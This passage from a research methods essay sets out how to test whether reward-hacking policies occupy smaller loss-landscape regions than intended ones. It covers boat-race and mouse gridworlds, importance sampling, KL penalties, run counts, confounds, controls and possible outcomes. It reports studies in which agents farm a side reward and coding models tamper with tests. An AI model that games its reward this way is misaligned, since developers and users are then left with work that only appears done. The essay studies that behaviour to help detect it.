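The cleanest way to equalize reward is to use a game, such as the boat race, in which the two behaviors earn exactly the same reward when performed perfectly. Trained policies still make occasional mistakes, however, so their rewards can differ. When every episode starts in the same corner, a boat that steps on and off one arrow tile visits each of its two tiles 50 times in 100 steps, while a lapping boat visits each of its eight tiles 12 or 13 times. The exploiting policy therefore gets about four times as much practice per tile and will probably have lower regret after equal training. Random starting positions reduce this imbalance.

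The experimenter can remove the remaining gap by multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by a constant. A larger constant makes the policy choose its most likely move more often. If that move is already optimal on every tile, some constant brings the policy's regret to exactly 0.001. Rescaling also changes how often the boat goes forward from an arrow tile, so the experimenter should check the policy's label again afterward.

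A second way is to save checkpoints during training and compare those with equal returns. This works in games without a tie, but it may compare a finished policy with one that is still learning. λ describes the surface around a minimum, and the unfinished policy isn't at one. Estimated returns are also noisy, so if the experimenter picks checkpoints whose estimates hit a target, some will have hit it by luck, and their actual returns will be closer to their group's average.

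A third way is to measure every policy and adjust for return statistically, for example by fitting

λ̂ = a + b·(1 for exploits, 0 for intended policies) + k·G.

Here b is the estimated difference at equal regret. The formula assumes that λ̂ changes with regret at the same rate k everywhere, but in the cheese game the rate differed between phases. If all the exploits earn more than all the intended policies, b depends entirely on extrapolation.

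Adjusting for regret can also hide a real effect. Noisy training keeps a policy some distance from the minimum of its basin, and regret at that distance is higher in a sharper basin. If exploits are sharper, they may have higher regret for that reason, and adjusting for regret would then remove part of the difference the experiment is meant to detect. Choosing checkpoints by return has the same problem. In small games, one remedy is to finish every run by using gradient descent to optimize the exactly calculated return, which has no sampling noise.

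For a first test, an exact tie should carry the comparison, with regression only as a check on small leftover gaps.

### One surface for every policy

The experimenter should score both policies on the same proxy regret, whatever reward each was trained on. Andriushchenko and colleagues similarly compare sharpness only between classifiers on the same loss surface, and always on the same training examples without augmentation, even if training used augmentation. Elliott and colleagues note that policies trained with different discounts or different mixtures of cheese positions can be compared by estimating λ on one fixed version of the game. For the boat race, this means fixing the starting positions, episode length and discount.

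It is tempting to record episodes from one policy and reuse them to score others. Importance weighting makes this possible in principle. For episodes τ recorded from a policy with weights w′, Elliott and colleagues define the estimate

G_n(w) = the average of [q_w(τ) / q_w′(τ)] · g(τ),

where g(τ) is the regret of the episode and q is the probability that a policy produces it. The game's own probabilities cancel, so the ratio is just a product of action probabilities. On average over endless repetitions, the estimate is correct.

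Importance sampling can need an impractical number of recorded episodes. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that, under conditions that often hold, the number is roughly exp(D), where D is the KL divergence of the recorded policy from the new one over whole episodes. Suppose a lapping boat goes forward from arrow tiles with probability 0.99, an exploiting boat does so with probability 0.01, and they act the same everywhere else. Each choice on an arrow tile adds 4.5 nats to D, and an episode contains 50 of these choices, so D is about 225. Scoring the exploit from recorded laps would therefore take about 10⁹⁸ episodes.

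With fewer episodes, the estimated regret is misleadingly low. A typical recorded lap gets a weight of about 10⁻⁹⁸, so the estimate is practically zero however badly the new policy plays, and a region could look flat only because the perturbed policies no longer resemble the recorded one. The return estimate in the null-space study has a related weakness. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues standardize the advantages, so the estimate is zero at the starting policy. It would also be zero for a policy that never took any of the recorded actions, as if its return hadn't changed. They collect new episodes along the way, which limits the problem.

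Even a small change to a policy can require too many recorded episodes. If the lapping boat's probability of going forward drops from 0.99 to 0.9, about 1,400 episodes are enough, but a drop to 0.8 requires about 2 billion. Dividing by the sum of the weights is a common fix, but it leaves the requirement essentially the same. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) derives an error term that shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many episodes.

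Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging the estimate by its observed variance, which can be small when the rare, very large weights are missing from the sample. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) suggests checking that the average weight is close to 1 and that the effective sample size is close to the actual sample size.

Small gridworlds avoid the problem altogether. Let μ_t(s) be the probability that the boat is on tile s at step t. Starting from the fixed starting positions, the experimenter applies the policy's action probabilities to get μ_t for each later step, and adds up

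R(w) = Σ γ^t · μ_t(s) · π_w(a|s) · r(s, a)

over all steps, tiles and moves. With 100 steps, eight tiles and four moves, the sum has 3,200 terms. Each perturbed policy is scored on the tiles that it would itself visit, and no recorded episodes are involved.

This isn't possible with language models, so each perturbed model has to produce new answers to a common set of prompts. If a model fails on 1 percent of its answers, measuring its regret with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 10,000 answers for each setting of the weights.

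### Penalties that change the surface

Many training methods subtract a KL penalty, β times the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the model before training. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

If an exploit and an honest answer earn equal rewards, the best policy produces them in the same proportion as the reference policy does. The penalty therefore favors whichever behavior is more likely under the reference policy.

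*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that regret on the penalized surface equals β times the KL divergence from π*. Suppose the reference produces honest answers 99 times as often as exploits, both earn the top reward, and all other answers are negligible. A policy that always exploits and one that is always honest both have zero regret on the unpenalized surface. On the penalized surface with β = 0.05, their regrets are about 0.23 and 0.0005, respectively.

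*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for comparing any two policies under the penalty. A policy that is D nats farther from the reference than another needs βD more return to match it. With β = 0.05 and D = 10, the extra return is 0.5.

An entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable actions, has a similar effect. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats the KL penalty as an entropy bonus plus a term that depends on the reference policy. It proves that the best policy is unique and gives every action some probability, provided the reference policy does too, so a deterministic exploit and a deterministic intended policy can't both be optimal.

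The penalty itself can also add steepness. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows that gradients explode when a Gaussian reference policy has very little variance. For a reference with standard deviation σ, the penalty contributes a curvature of β/σ² in the mean action. With β = 0.05, this is 5 when σ is 0.1 and 500 when σ is 0.01. A policy could therefore look sharp just because the reference has very little variance in the situations that the policy visits.

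The experimenter should measure proxy regret without any penalty. If training needs a penalty, the experimenter should fade it out before training ends, so that the policies can settle on the surface where they will be measured. Ackermann and colleagues periodically replaced the reference, which changed the penalized surface each time, so penalized measurements from before and after a replacement wouldn't be comparable.

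### Other differences between the policies

The experimenter chooses some of the remaining conditions, such as the learning rate, and can make them equal. Others, such as the size of the weights, result from training, and matching them can hide a real effect. If exploits need smaller weights, comparing only networks with equally large weights removes part of the difference between exploits and intended policies. It's safer to report the comparison both with and without adjusting for conditions that result from training.

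**Learning rate and optimizer.** The learning rate alone can change sharpness, as described earlier. Andriushchenko and colleagues link the benefits of high learning rates to noise in SGD. That noise also depends on the batch size, momentum and, in some networks, weight decay, so all runs should share these settings too. If the experimenter needs several settings to get enough examples of both behaviors, they should compare only policies trained with the same settings.

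**Training after convergence.** In the cheese game, the estimate of λ kept falling after the policy had stopped changing. If the exploit emerges at update 1,000 and laps at update 4,000, measuring both at update 8,000 gives the exploit 3,000 more updates in which to simplify. The experimenter can instead count updates from when regret first falls below a fixed level, but then the total number of updates differs. It's therefore worth comparing the policies both at equal total updates and at equal updates since convergence. Elliott and colleagues used a constant learning rate, which keeps the schedule from adding another difference.

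**Entropy and the scale of action scores.** As shown earlier, a more confident policy looks flatter. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues trained ten policies at each of five strengths of entropy bonus. They found that the bonus was related to robustness against noisy observations, and that their complexity measures could describe this relationship. If the two groups are trained with different bonuses, the effect of the bonus could therefore be mistaken for an effect of reward hacking. Scaling the final layer to a fixed regret, as described above, makes policies about equally confident on average. The experimenter should also compare their entropy tile by tile, because a policy that is very uncertain on one tile can have the same regret as a policy that is slightly uncertain on many.

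**Weight norm.** Larger weights can make a region look smaller or flatter, depending on the measure. Weight norms in the cheese game ranged from 70 to 77. If every weight had an initial variance of 0.01, a region at norm 77 would be about 10²²³⁴⁴ times less probable under the distribution of initial weights than a region of the same shape at norm 70. But a perturbation of fixed length is about 9 percent smaller relative to the larger weights, which tends to make the policy look flatter. The experimenter should convert the networks to the standard form that removes differences due to rescaling, then compare norms between groups and check whether the result holds among policies with similar norms.

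The two policies should be at similar distances from their initial weights. A behavior that takes longer to learn may end up farther away, where the initialization distribution is less dense. A policy that stays close may also inherit the geometry of its starting point, which is a particular concern for language models that share a pretrained base. Experimenters can control for this by drawing all initial weights in the same way and, where possible, comparing exploit and intended policies that started from the same weights and diverged because of random sampling. However, distance is a poor measure of how much a network has changed. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues moved an image classifier's weights by 1.3 percent of their norm, and its internal representations became less similar to the original's than an untrained network's are, while its accuracy fell by less than 1 percent.

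### Crossing behavior with the training objective

If exploiting policies are trained on the proxy reward and intended policies on the true reward, a difference in region size could come from either the behavior or the training objective, as with the poisoned classifiers. To separate the two effects, the experimenter can train some policies on each reward, sort them all by behavior, and measure every one on the proxy surface.

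In the boat race, this gives lapping policies from both rewards but exploits only from the proxy. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues turned three lapping policies into exploits by moving the policies' weights along flat directions, so their method is probably biased toward flat exploits.

Mirror-image rewards could fill the missing group. The closed version of the game subtracts 3 points when the boat leaves an arrow tile backward, so only laps gain points overall. If the game instead subtracts 3 points when the boat leaves forward, only the exploit does. In each version, the favored behavior earns half a point per step and the other loses one point per step. Both behaviors remain optimal in the original game, where the experimenter measures all four groups.

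Suppose the average estimates of λ on the original game's surface were:

| Training reward | Laps | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Original proxy, which pays for both | 300 | 290 |
| Modified reward, which pays for only one | 340 | 330 |

Exploits are 10 lower than laps in both rows, and the modified rewards add 40 in both columns. An experimenter who compared only laps from the modified reward with exploits from the proxy would find a difference of 50, but 40 of that would come from the training objective.

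The two rows also have different weaknesses. On the original proxy, each run settles on a behavior by itself, so the runs that become exploits may have started from unusual weights. With the modified rewards, the experimenter assigns the behavior and can train both policies from the same initial weights, but neither policy had an alternative that earned equal reward. If exploits had a much lower λ on the original proxy but not with the modified rewards, the cause would more likely be how training selects exploits than the behavior itself.

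A coding experiment could use the same design by training models with and without access to the tests, sorting them by whether they tamper, and scoring them all with access. Models trained without access can't learn to tamper, so filling the fourth group would require rewarding models only for tampering. This might teach cruder tampering than models discover on their own, so the experimenter would have to check that the two groups of exploits behave alike.

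## How many training runs are needed, and what counts as one observation?

A difference in average λ between exploits and intended policies means little until we know how much λ varies among policies of the same kind. The hypothesis is about the policies that training produces, and each run produces one policy, so an experimenter has to measure how much λ varies between independently trained runs.

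### One run, one observation

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes a researcher who simulates a million network packets in a single run and reports a sample size of a million. The packets share one seed and one network layout, so the researcher has measured one run a million times. This mistake, called pseudoreplication, is easy to make with λ because five sampling chains at each of six checkpoints give 30 estimates from a single policy's training run. Extra chains make the estimate of λ for that policy more precise, and extra checkpoints show how λ changed during its training, but neither shows what λ would have been with another seed.

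The numbers are nested: chains within checkpoints, checkpoints within runs, and runs within environments. A mixed model gives each level its own random deviation:

λ̂ = a + b·E + game + run + checkpoint + chain.

E is 1 for exploits and 0 for intended policies, and b is the difference we want to know. Within one game, the average of a group with R runs, K checkpoints per run and C chains per checkpoint has the variance

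σ²_run/R + σ²_checkpoint/(RK) + σ²_chain/(RKC).

More checkpoints and chains shrink only the last two terms. Suppose the standard deviations are 60 between runs, 50 between checkpoints of one run and 75 between chains at one checkpoint. With five runs per group and 30 estimates per run, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 41. Treating all 150 estimates in each group as independent would give 12.5, so a difference of 41, which chance alone often produces, would look more than three standard errors from zero.

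*Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) shows the problem in real data from another field. Treating 90 pairs of results as independent overstated the sample size about tenfold. The differences were statistically significant when the analysis counted all 90 pairs, but not when it counted only the independent cases.

The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number before doing any statistics. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) averages the three test episodes for each seed, then calculates the uncertainty from the ten seed averages. For λ, the experimenter would average the chains at each checkpoint, then average the checkpoints in each run. A mixed model gives practically the same answer if every run has the same number of chains and checkpoints, but it is more useful when some chains diverge and leave missing estimates.

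The same reasoning applies to environments. If the true difference between exploits and intended policies has a standard deviation of 40 across games, the average over four games has a standard error of at least 20, however many runs each game has. Hundreds of runs of the boat race can answer the question only for that game.

In Jose and Stastny's study of models that exploit coding tests, the error bars in the main results pooled evaluation samples from different runs, which they say can understate the variation between runs. In an appendix, they corrected for this by reducing each run to one score and comparing four runs with five. The two groups' scores didn't overlap, and an exact permutation test gave p = 0.008 (1/126). That is the lowest possible value for groups of these sizes, because there are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five. With three runs per group there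 are only 20 ways, and a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.1.

### How many runs a difference requires

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard formula for comparing two groups. For a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference Δ, each group needs

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 16σ²/Δ²

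runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The table uses σ = 85, the spread reported for the final phase of the cheese game. The last two columns give the expected number of runs needed to collect enough of both policies.

| Difference in λ | Runs per group | Total if half the runs find the exploit | Total if one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
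| 100 | about 12 | 24 | 120 |
| 50 | about 46 | 92 | 460 |
| 20 | about 290 | 580 | 2,900 |

The formula gives slightly low estimates for groups smaller than about 30. When exploits are rare, their number also varies by chance. On average, 460 runs yield 46 exploits, but you need about 550 runs for a 90 percent chance of getting at least 46.

The value of 85 is only a rough guide. Elliott and colleagues seem to have pooled checkpoints from each run, so it mixes variation within runs with variation between them. The spread between run averages could be smaller, but their estimates were noisier when two behaviors tied, which this test requires. Pilot runs of both kinds in the actual environment would give a better estimate of σ.

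Training language models this many times would take a lot of compute. *Steering RL Training*, which compares ways to prevent reward hacking in a model with 4 billion weights, reports about three hours on four H200 processors per run. At that rate, 460 runs would take about 5,500 processor-hours, not including the time to measure λ. Using the small boat-race networks avoids most of this computation.

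### Getting by with fewer runs

If only one run in ten finds the exploit, training also produces hundreds of spare intended policies. Measuring all of them makes the intended average very precise, so fewer exploiting policies are needed. About 26 exploiting policies and 230 intended ones give the same precision as 46 of each, which cuts the training from 460 runs to 256. If the environment's dial can raise the exploit rate to one half, 92 runs at that setting are enough.

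Less noisy estimates reduce the number of runs needed, but only up to a point. In the earlier example, the assumed standard deviations give a total of 85 for one checkpoint with five chains. Averaging six checkpoints lowers that total to about 65, which reduces the number of runs needed to detect a difference of 50 from 46 per group to 27. Even unlimited chains and checkpoints would reduce it only to 23, because the standard deviation of 60 between runs would remain. The checkpoints should come from the same stage of training in every run, since λ̂ can drift after the policy has settled.

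Pairing can remove part of the variation between runs. The experimenter saves a checkpoint before the policy has settled on either behavior, makes several copies, and continues training each with fresh random numbers. If one copy becomes an exploit and another an intended policy, their difference no longer includes whatever they inherited from the checkpoint. Krishnamachari's formula for paired comparisons is

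n ≈ 8s²/Δ² pairs, with s² = 2σ²(1 − ρ),

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and ρ is the correlation between the λs of the two policies in a pair. For a difference of 50, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the requirement to 23 pairs, and a correlation of 0.8 to about 9. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for policies that branch from one checkpoint, so it needs a pilot too.

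When several branches are trained from a checkpoint of one run, the original run counts as the independent observation. Twenty branches from one checkpoint give a precise comparison for that checkpoint but little evidence about others. Branches that split too early share almost no training history, and those that split too late all end in the same behavior, so a sensible pilot would branch at several times and look for one where reward hacking and the intended behavior are both still common outcomes.

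*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used a related design to compare two checkpoints of a language model, training both on identical answers and identical random rewards in 16 paired replicates. The data therefore could not explain why one checkpoint gained more than the other. Policies that collect their own data can't share everything, but they can share starting positions and other randomness in the game. Krishnamachari warns against having both policies in a pair share one random number generator, because they may use its numbers at different rates, and their random events would then no longer match. The game and each policy should have separate generators.

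### What seeds have changed in practice

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, with identical settings but different random seeds. Splitting the runs into two groups of five produced learning curves that differed significantly (p = 0.0016), even though only the seeds differed. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer show how to choose the number of seeds from the error rates a researcher will accept, and warn that the usual tests can misjudge those rates when the data violate the tests' assumptions.

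In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the sign depended on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates that its language-model fine-tuning experiments would need about 11 seeds per condition to detect their largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of seeds needed, as the formula predicts.

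An average also may not match any single run. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained each method with 50 seeds, and one method's returns split into a tight cluster of low values and a broad range of higher ones. If λ split the same way among the exploits, the group average would not show that there were two kinds of exploit, so a report should plot every run.

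Reward hacking is especially prone to such splits, because an agent often either finds a loophole during training or never does. The clearest case is in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), where an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also earned a reward for relieving artificial "needs", one of which it could relieve by picking up an object. Some agents learned to drop the key and pick it up repeatedly, which Metoyer calls farming. At one rate of need growth, 9 of 20 seeds farmed and the other 11 solved the task. A separate set of 20 seeds also produced 9 farmers. Even so, the 95 percent confidence interval for 9 out of 20 is wide, from 23 to 68 percent.

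The split depended heavily on the settings. Farming appeared in no seeds when needs grew four times more slowly, and in 18 of 20 when they grew a third faster. At the original growth rate, switching off a routine rescaling step in the learning algorithm reduced farming from 27 of 60 runs to none, without changing the reward. This is more evidence that the frequency of an exploit can change while the surface stays the same. But farming produced a lower return than reaching the goal, so these runs don't allow a comparison at equal return.

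*Steering RL Training* found a similar pattern with three seeds per condition. Most runs with an intervention either avoided hacking entirely or ended up hacking 40 to 60 percent of the time. One intervention had an average hacking rate of 15 percent because one run learned to hack and the other two did not. According to the post, a single run "would often have led to incorrect conclusions".

| Study | Runs per condition | Differences between seeds |
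|---|---|---|
| Metoyer | 20 in the later rounds | 9 farmed and 11 solved the task at one setting |
| Jose and Stastny | 5 or 4 | Some runs never learned to exploit, others exploited almost always |
| Wu and Tang | 5 | All five went through the same stages |
| *Steering RL Training* | 3 | Most interventions worked fully or failed badly |
| Golechha and colleagues | 2 | Both seeds agreed when the prompt left out the exploits |
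| Heath | Mostly 1 | Too few runs to tell |

Seeds don't always matter, but an experimenter has to run several to find out. Heath also notes that runs of the camera game can differ even with the same seed, because the software isn't fully deterministic. Such runs still aren't independent of each other.

### Runs that sort themselves

In an ordinary experiment, the researcher decides who gets which treatment, but here the training process determines whether a run produces an exploit or an intended policy. Whatever led some runs to produce exploits may also have caused the difference in geometry between the two groups, and adding more runs would not rule this out.

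Suppose some initial weights make a network slow to explore and also raise its final λ by 40, whatever it learns. If 80 percent of exploits but only 30 percent of intended policies started from such weights, the average λ will be 20 higher for exploits, even if being an exploit has no effect on λ. Training thousands of runs would only make this misleading difference more statistically significant.

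Adjusting for the cause would help if anyone knew what it was, but plausible guesses can be wrong. Metoyer suspected that agents farmed because they got into the habit before they first found the goal. To test this, he started some agents in the goal room early in training and predicted that at most 4 of 20 would farm. Ten did, compared with 9 without the change. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) reports that six of eight runs with one method learned to solve hard equations, while the others stalled on easy ones. The researchers tested three natural explanations, including inactive units in the network, and found no evidence for any.

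Branching from a shared checkpoint removes causes from before the branch, such as the initial weights, but not causes that arise afterward. For example, one branch might happen to take larger steps, which could both push it into the exploit and change its λ.

Randomization deals with these as well. The experimenter makes two copies of each checkpoint and tosses a coin to decide which gets a short push toward the exploit and which toward the intended behavior. The push could be a few hundred updates with the mirror-image rewards described earlier. Both copies then train on the original proxy for the same, much longer time.

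Some copies will ignore the push, and dropping them would bring self-selection back. It is better to compare all copies by the push they received. If 90 percent of those pushed toward the exploit end up exploiting, compared with 10 percent of the others, and their average λ is 32 higher, the estimated effect of exploiting is

32 / (0.9 − 0.1) = 40.

This applies to policies whose behavior the push changed. It also assumes that the push affects λ only through behavior, which is doubtful because the two pushes are different training histories. The long final phase should weaken any remaining effect of those histories. Comparing pushed policies with policies that reached the same behavior without a push partly checks the assumption.

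Training a network to imitate an exploit seeds it more directly and gives almost complete control over the label, but it is less realistic. Ordinary training might find only exploits that occupy large regions, while imitation can place a policy in a small region that no unassisted run would reach. Seeded exploits might therefore have smaller basins than those that arise in practice.

Self-sorted runs test whether the exploits that training finds occupy smaller regions, which a developer who wants to detect those exploits would need to know. Randomized runs test whether exploiting itself makes the region smaller, which matters more for explaining the difference. I expect most of the confusion to come from treating an answer to one question as an answer to the other, so a study should include both designs if resources allow.

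### What to fix in advance

An experimenter with dozens of possible measures and settings can nearly always find some combination that makes exploits look sharper. Writing down the choices before the main runs prevents this. Metoyer did so for 23 hypotheses, and the results failed to support 9 of them. From the third round on, he also recorded a digital fingerprint of each plan, so readers can check that the published file is the one he fingerprinted. But no outside service recorded the dates, so readers have to take his word for when he wrote the plans. A public registry would provide an independent record of the dates.

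The plan should fix at least the following:

- **Labels.** Write down the thresholds of true return and the number of test episodes. Try the rule on policies that have learned nothing. Metoyer counted more than five paid repeats per episode as farming, but agents that never learned the task could pass that mark just by wandering through long episodes.
- **The primary measure.** Choose one, such as λ̂ averaged over set checkpoints or local volume at one tolerance, and say which test will compare the run averages. Report the other measures whatever they show.
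- **The number of runs.** Set the total, or a rule for stopping that depends only on how many policies of each kind have appeared. Stopping as soon as the difference becomes significant raises the chance of a false alarm well above 5 percent.
- **Exclusions.** Say what counts as a failed run or a diverged chain. Krishnamachari advises against excluding a run because of its result, and recommends reporting the number excluded and showing the analysis with and without them. Give these numbers separately for exploits and intended policies, as for negative estimates of λ.
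- **Sampler settings.** Record the settings chosen on the pilot policies, including the number of chains, and keep them fixed. Whoever runs the sampler should work from files with random names, without knowing which policies are exploits.

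## Which results would support the claim, and which would refute it?

Before the main runs, the experimenter should also write in the plan what each possible result would mean. This depends on how general the claim is. If most exploits occupy smaller regions but some don't, that would refute the claim that they always do but support the claim that they tend to.

### Always, or usually?

No experiment is needed to refute the claim that every exploit occupies a smaller region than the intended policy. Changing the true reward can swap which policy counts as the exploit and which as the intended one without changing either region, as in the example of the boat that should guard its corner. If the exploit had the smaller region before the swap, the new exploit has the larger one.

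A defender of the claim can reply that this example is contrived, since nobody who wanted a boat to stay in a corner would reward it for hitting targets. That reply limits the claim to proxies that people might reasonably choose. An experimenter can then test the claim on a stated class, such as all the exploits that PPO finds in published grid games with adjusted payoffs. Finding one game in that class where exploits reliably occupy larger regions than intended policies would refute it.

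However, an experimenter who tests many games will sometimes find a counterexample by chance. If there were no real differences in any of 20 games, the chance that at least one would show significantly larger regions for exploits is about 40 percent, using two-sided tests at the usual 5 percent level. A counterexample should therefore be replicated in a second set of runs with new seeds.

A tendency can hold despite counterexamples, but establishing one requires a sample of environments. The simplest test counts the games in which exploits have the smaller average region. If both directions were equally likely, five games would all come out in the same direction 1 time in 16, which misses the 5 percent significance threshold. Six out of six would pass it, as would 10 out of 12.

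This calculation treats the games as a random sample from a population of exploits, which the experimenter has to specify. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluations of language models, lists several kinds of reward hacking, including exploiting test suites, degrading the quality of solutions and manipulating the execution environment. It advises against pooling reports of reward hacking into one rate. The same caution applies to basin sizes, because an average over ten exploits that tamper with tests and two that do something else mostly reflects the test tampering.

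The population also depends on which loopholes the designers have already closed. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests language models that use tools, hardening the environment cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success stayed at about 83 percent. The remaining exploits may differ from those removed. If hardening mostly removed simple exploits that occupy large regions, exploits could tend to occupy larger regions before hardening and smaller ones afterward.

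### How small is no difference?

Suppose the average λ̂ is 5 higher for exploits than for intended policies, but the difference isn't statistically significant. There may be no real difference, or too few runs to detect one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing to tell these cases apart. The researcher first sets a margin, the range of differences too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out differences above and below that range. If they rule out both, the groups are equivalent within the margin.

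Checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin gives the same result. Drug researchers do this to compare two versions of a drug, which they count as equivalent if the interval for the ratio between them lies within 0.80 to 1.25.

The table uses a margin of 35 in either direction and a standard deviation of 85 between runs, which is the spread from the last phase of the cheese game. A positive difference means the exploits have the higher λ̂.

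| Runs per group | Difference in λ̂ | 90 percent interval | 95 percent interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +5 | −40 to 50 | −49 to 59 | Undetermined |
| 100 | +5 | −15 to 25 | −19 to 29 | Equivalent |
| 400 | +15 | 5 to 25 | 3 to 27 | Exploits higher, but by too little to matter |
| 100 | +30 | 10 to 50 | 6 to 54 | Exploits higher, perhaps by too little to matter |
| 100 | +60 | 40 to 80 | 36 to 84 | Exploits higher by more than the margin |

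Both experiments with a difference of 5 would give a nonsignificant result in an ordinary test, but only the larger experiment is evidence that the difference is small.

Showing equivalence takes slightly more policies than detecting a difference of the same size. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives a formula that, for 80 percent power and a true difference of zero, works out to about 17σ²/Δ² policies per group, where Δ is the margin. A margin of 35 therefore requires about 100 policies of each kind. If one training run in ten finds the exploit, getting 100 reward-hacking policies takes about 1,000 runs per game.

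Tomek and colleagues suggest setting the margin at the smallest difference that would still support the theory, but here that difference is too small to be practical. Other things being equal, an idealized learner that has seen n episodes favors the region with the lower λ by a factor of n^Δλ. With 10,000 episodes, a difference of only 2 in λ gives odds of 100 million to 1, and ruling out a difference that small would take about 31,000 runs per group.

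Lakens proposes that fields without a usable theoretical limit use the smallest effect that their resources can reliably examine. With 100 runs per group, that is a difference in λ of about 35, or about a sixth of the gap between the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking mice. An equivalence result at this margin would show that whether a policy is an exploit affects λ much less than whether the mouse seeks the corner or the cheese. It couldn't show that the remaining difference is too small to affect learning.

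### Checking that the method can find a difference

Exploits and intended policies might also look alike because the measurement is insensitive. A positive control guards against this by including a difference of known size. The boat race makes one easy to build, because 9,088 of the network's weights have no effect on the policy. The experimenter takes a random half of the lapping policies, picks 100 of these idle weights in each, and adds a penalty for moving them:

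G′(w) = G(w) + 10 × Σ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

Each penalized weight adds one squared direction, which raises λ by ½. The true average difference between the halves is therefore 50, apart from chance differences between the policies in each half. With the sampler settings from the cheese game, the penalty should raise λ̂ by about 49.5. If the full analysis fails to detect this difference at the planned number of runs, it would probably also miss a difference of 50 between exploits and laps.

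This is an easy control, because the penalized weights don't interact with any others. A harder control would imitate the poisoned classifiers by training some boats to make prescribed moves on extra boards that never occur in the game. These boats would probably have smaller regions on the game's own surface, but nobody knows by how much. Which policies have the smaller regions can change during training, as it did with one poisoned classifier, so the control should use fully trained policies.

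A negative control compares two groups of intended policies that can't differ systematically. One group learns to lap the usual board clockwise, and the other learns to lap its mirror image counterclockwise. The network is fully connected and its random initial weights favor no position on the board, so λ has the same distribution in both groups, and the analysis should find them equivalent. If it repeatedly finds a difference, there is a fault in the labels, the sampler or the statistics.

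A more demanding test compares laps that emerged early in training with laps that emerged late. A difference between early and late laps would be real but unrelated to reward hacking. Because exploits tend to emerge earlier than laps, this effect could also explain part of any difference between exploits and laps.

### The possible outcomes

Suppose an experimenter studies 12 games, with 100 exploit policies and 100 intended policies per game, and uses a margin of 35. All the results below are invented, and each difference is the exploit value minus the intended value.

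| Outcome | Result | "Always smaller" | "Tend to be smaller" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits smaller on every invariant measure | λ̂ 60 to 140 higher in all 12 games; volume and adaptive sharpness agree | Supports it | Supports it |
| One counterexample | The same in 11 games, but λ̂ 70 lower in the twelfth | Refutes it | Supports it |
| Exploits larger | λ̂ 60 to 120 lower in 10 games | Refutes it | Refutes it and supports the opposite tendency |
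| No difference | Equivalent in all 12 games | Refutes it for differences above 35 | Refutes it for differences above 35 |
| Measures disagree | λ̂ 40 higher, but volume 10¹⁵ times larger at a tolerance of 0.05 | Depends on the measure chosen in advance | Depends on the measure chosen in advance |
| Difference vanishes at equal returns | λ̂ 45 higher before matching, 5 higher after | Same as no difference | Same as no difference |
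| Difference follows complexity | λ̂ 95 higher for complex exploits, 85 lower for simple ones | Refutes it | Depends on the mix of exploits |
| Sign flips for no known reason | λ̂ 80 higher in five games, 75 lower in four, level in three | Refutes it | Settles nothing |
| A control fails | Any | Settles nothing | Settles nothing |

Finding that exploits occupy smaller regions in all 12 games can't prove the universal claim. If exploits had larger regions in a fifth of the games in the class, a random sample of 12 would still miss all of those games about 7 percent of the time.

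λ and volume can rank the two regions differently and both be correct. In the table's example, if both volumes keep following their power laws, the exploit's region becomes smaller than the intended policy's at tolerances below about 0.02. The experimenter should report this crossing point but base the verdict on the measure named in the plan.

If the difference in λ̂ disappears when policies are matched on return, unequal returns may have created it. Suppose laps have a regret of 0.041 and exploits have a regret of 0.001. With nβ = 1,000, the extra regret lowers the λ̂ of laps by about 40, which would explain nearly all of a difference of 45. But some ways of matching can also remove a real effect, so the result is more convincing if the difference also disappears in a game where laps and exploits earn exactly the same return.

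The easiest result to misread is one in which λ depends mostly on complexity rather than exploit status. Under the two-by-two design described earlier, a difference of +95 for complex exploits and −85 for simple ones means that exploit status adds 5 to λ and complexity adds 90. If 9 of the 12 exploits were complex, the average difference would be +50. If only 3 were, it would be −40. The claim that exploits tend to occupy smaller regions would then be true of one collection of games and false of another, even with the same two effects in both. It could still be a useful rule of thumb for the first collection, but mainly because most exploits there are complex.

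When the sign flips without an obvious pattern, averaging doesn't help much. In the table's example, the average difference is about +8, with a 95 percent interval from −36 to 53. Showing that the average lies within the margin would take about 35 games. It's probably more useful to look for what determines the sign. The learning rate is one candidate, since Andriushchenko and colleagues linked it to similar reversals in supervised learning. If the experimenter finds an explanation after seeing the results, it needs to be confirmed on new games.

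### Does size predict frequency?

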